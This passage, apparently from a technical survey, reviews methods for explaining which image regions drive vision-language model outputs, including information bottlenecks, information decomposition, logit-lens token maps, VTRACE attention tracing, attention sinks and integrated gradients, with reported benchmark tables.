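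As with zero scores in IBA, even a correct empty map doesn't show that the model ignored the photo when it wrote "yellow". One test is to swap in a photo of a green banana, keep the same opening words, and see whether the next word changes.

The map also depends on how much of the answer it explains. The model probably did need the photo to produce the word "banana". If the fit term adds the log-probabilities of "banana" and "yellow", the mask has to keep the banana visible so that the model can predict the first word.

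### How much information, and what kind

Wen and colleagues' survey contrasts bottlenecks, which measure how much information the image supplies, with information decomposition, which identifies what kind it is. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, split the information about an answer into a part that image and text share, a part unique to each, and a part present only in their combination (synergy). After "The banana is", the information that the banana is yellow is shared. For the question "What colour is the cup?", the information is synergy, because neither the question nor the photo determines the answer alone. A bottleneck that holds the words fixed can detect only the image's unique part and the synergy, so shared information doesn't appear in its map. Xiu and colleagues tested 26 models on four sets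 of multiple-choice questions, replacing one input at a time with noise of matching mean and variance, much as IBA does with a fully closed mask. The shared part and the image's unique part were consistently small. Synergy was high on a general reasoning set and on one of two hallucination tests, while the text's unique part was larger on the other hallucination test and on medical questions. So little may have been shared because multiple-choice questions rarely reveal their answers, and results for captions could differ. These results describe whole datasets and can't show where in a photo the information lies.

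### Two other uses of the bottleneck

Yu and colleagues used M2IB's objective in work on speeding up LLaVA by removing image tokens. In a preliminary analysis, they made M2IB maps for image-question pairs and found that nouns such as "dog" and "wooden bench" scored highest among the words. These maps don't explain LLaVA's answers, because the fit term was the cosine similarity between the image and the question. The map for "What colour is the banana?" would be the same whether LLaVA answered "yellow" or "green".

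Their pruning method, ICCTP, first keeps the image tokens that receive the most attention from the vision encoder's summary token. It then groups the remaining tokens around the nouns in the question and keeps the best in each group, ranked by their similarity to the noun and by the summary token's attention. Removing 94.4% of the image tokens, which leaves about 32 of LLaVA-1.5's 576, preserved 90.02% of the original accuracy. This is good evidence that most image tokens are dispensable for these questions, and that the nouns help identify which ones to keep. It doesn't test whether the bottleneck maps were accurate, because ICCTP doesn't use the bottleneck scores.

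*VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a bottleneck to detect hallucination, where the model describes something that isn't in the photo. For each generated token, it collects the outputs of every attention head in every layer. A small separate network, the probe, compresses these outputs into a noisy vector and predicts from it whether the token is a hallucination. The probe is trained on labelled examples with the usual two-part bottleneck loss. Because the bottleneck is inside the probe, the vision-language model runs as usual.

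The table compares VIB-Probe with DHCP, the earlier detector with the best averages in the paper's tests. Scores are areas under the ROC curve, averaged over four models. The area is the chance, in percent, that the detector rates a random hallucination as riskier than a random correct item, so guessing would score 50.

| Test | DHCP | VIB-Probe |
|---|---|---|
| POPE (yes-or-no questions about objects) | 95.10 | 95.92 |
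| AMBER | 83.70 | 84.46 |
| M-HalDetect (generated text) | 84.76 | 86.71 |
| COCO captions (generated text) | 72.98 | 74.95 |

The gains are small but consistent across the averages. The gradient of VIB-Probe's risk score also partly explains its warnings by showing which attention heads raised the score. Zhang and colleagues weaken those heads and let the model generate the token again. But the probe doesn't score image regions.

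### Reading words from the patches

Several recent methods make a map for each generated word with the "logit lens", which applies the model's output layer to vectors inside the network. If fᵢ is the vector at image token i and w is the output layer's vector for the word "fork", the token's score for "fork" is fᵢ · w. Computing this score requires no gradients or masks.

In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that such maps often overlap. In their example, the map for "fork" also highlights areas belonging to "plate", which the model had written earlier. Their method, TAM, subtracts a weighted average of the maps for the question and the earlier words from each word's map, then filters out isolated bright spots.

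*Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) attributes the overlap to the hidden state that produces each word, which already contains information from the earlier words. But the raw map uses the vectors at the image positions, which later words can't affect, so the raw map for "fork" would have been the same if the model had written "fork" before "plate". The overlap more likely occurs because related words have similar output vectors, much as Bilgiç and colleagues found for CLIP's text vectors. TAM may therefore make maps cleaner without removing any actual influence of "plate" on "fork".

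A later paper, *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), also subtracts a combination of earlier maps, but it gives more weight to words whose predictions have little in common with the current one, whereas TAM gives more weight to related words. Both papers report better maps, so part of the gain may come from subtracting whatever pattern most maps share. The later method also averages the maps from several resized or padded copies of the photo, which makes the result depend less on where the grid cuts an object.

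Both papers score the maps mainly by F1-IoU, the harmonic mean of two measures. The first is the map's IoU with the object's outline, for words that name an object. The second is how much of the map stays dark, for words such as "is" and "the". Both are necessary because a method can score well on the second by leaving nearly everything dark. Attention rollout did this, scoring 96.5% on the second measure but only 5.74% on the first, for an F1-IoU of about 10.8. On Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, Liang and colleagues report 39.10 for TAM and 44.45 for their own method on captioned COCO photos.

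This test would penalise a correct empty map. After "a knife and", the model may predict "fork" without using the photo, but an empty map for "fork" has an IoU of zero. The logit lens can't detect such cases because the score fᵢ · w doesn't depend on the earlier words. If the vectors fᵢ come from the last layer, they don't affect the answer, since the model predicts the next word from the last text position alone.

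Li and colleagues measured plausibility because hiding part of the photo can change the text, leaving no fixed output to compare. Holding the text fixed and measuring how the probability of the same words changes avoids this problem. Liang and colleagues define their response score this way, and the bottleneck above would use the same approach.

### Following attention through earlier words

In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, using fixed answers to six sets of visual reasoning questions. They ran insertion and deletion tests on the input tokens and measured the geometric mean of the original answer's token probabilities. Higher insertion and lower deletion scores are better, and a random ranking would score about the same on both.

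Their own method, VTRACE, is based on attention. For each pair of tokens, it measures how much the earlier one contributes to the later one's attention update, using the value vectors as well as the attention weights. It then adds up all indirect paths:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

W holds the direct contributions, I is the identity matrix, and γ sets the weight of longer paths. Suppose a patch of the banana contributes 0.5 to "banana" and 0.05 to "yellow", and "banana" contributes 0.6 to "yellow". With γ = 1, the patch's score for "yellow" is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35, seven times its direct contribution.

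In one example, the evidence was an officer's cap, which affected the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution, 51st by its strongest path and 2nd by all paths combined.

The table shows results on MMStar, one of the six sets. AttnLRP passes the output's score backwards through the layers by fixed rules. FlashTrace follows contributions through earlier words for a limited number of steps, and ReAGent replaces tokens and measures the effect.

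| Method | Image only: insertion / deletion | Image and text: insertion / deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.505 / 0.458 | 0.371 / 0.325 |
| Attention rollout | 0.539 / 0.439 | 0.501 / 0.273 |
| AttnLRP | 0.563 / 0.384 | 0.529 / 0.219 |
| FlashTrace | 0.555 / 0.394 | 0.554 / 0.204 |
| VTRACE | 0.600 / 0.352 | 0.581 / 0.180 |

VTRACE led on all six sets. ReAGent's two image scores are so close that its ranking of patches may be only slightly better than chance. The comparison covers eight methods but leaves out information-bottleneck methods and Chefer's method.

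Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier methods rank image tokens too low compared with text, so VTRACE rescales each group by how much the answer's probability falls without it. Removing this rescaling lowered the average insertion score for image and text together only from 0.610 to 0.602, while removing the indirect paths lowered it to 0.470.

VTRACE shows where information could have travelled, but a strong path doesn't mean that the answer depended on the patch. The banana's patch scores 0.35 for "yellow" even if replacing it with noise would barely change that word's probability. A bottleneck would test whether the answer depended on the patch.

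### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention although it supplies little relevant content. In language models, the marker at the beginning of the text is often a sink. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that some image tokens are too, getting high attention weights even though they have nothing to do with the text token in question. Their vectors have extreme values in the same features as the beginning marker's vector.

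These image tokens look like the high-norm background tokens that Darcet and colleagues found in vision transformers, but here the affected features match those of the language model. Adding registers to the vision encoder may therefore not remove these tokens. In a raw attention map, they could produce the same bright spots for "banana", "yellow" and "the".

Srikrishnan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *BlindSight*, found that some attention heads have patterns that depend little on the prompt. They sorted heads into types, including heads that attend mainly to attention sinks and heads that stay within one image. In prompts with several images, they skipped the attention each type seemed not to need. Average accuracy fell by only 0.78 percentage points across Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. When a head's pattern depends little on the prompt, its weights explain little about why the model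 gave a particular answer.

Sinks could also distort a bottleneck in the middle of the language model, much as long background tokens could distort M2IB's maps. If the model doesn't work normally without a sink, the mask has to keep it. By IBA's formula, a single feature 20 standard deviations from its mean transmits about 50 nats at λ = 0.5.

### Integrated gradients for the next word

In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to Qwen2.5-VL. They asked models to rate how concrete a word is, from 1 to 5, while showing them an image they should have ignored. With retrieved photos, ratings of abstract words often became less accurate. Qwen2.5-VL's root-mean-square error rose from 0.765 without an image to 1.069 with an ImageNet photo.

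To see how much the image contributed, they applied layer integrated gradients at the first block of the language model. The target was the logit of the predicted next token (its score before the softmax), and the baseline replaced the photo with a black image and the user's text with padding. Apart from this baseline, the calculation is much like NIB's, so it gives some idea of how NIB would work on a generative model.

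They show the result for one word, "nature", which people rated 2.92.

| Image shown | Image's share of the attribution | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.2% | 3 |
| Random noise | 4.5% | 3 |
| ImageNet photo | 7.8% | 5 |
| Wikimedia photo | 9.9% | 5 |

The image's share rose along with the error, but this result comes from one word and one wording of the question, and the integral used only 8 steps. The shares also sum absolute values, so evidence for and against the rating counts the same.

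Even the largest share is below 10%, although changing the image was enough to move the rating from 3 to 5. The text receives most of the attribution because the model couldn't give any rating without the instructions. Attributing the logit of "5" minus the logit of "3" would better show which tokens pushed the model towards the wrong rating.
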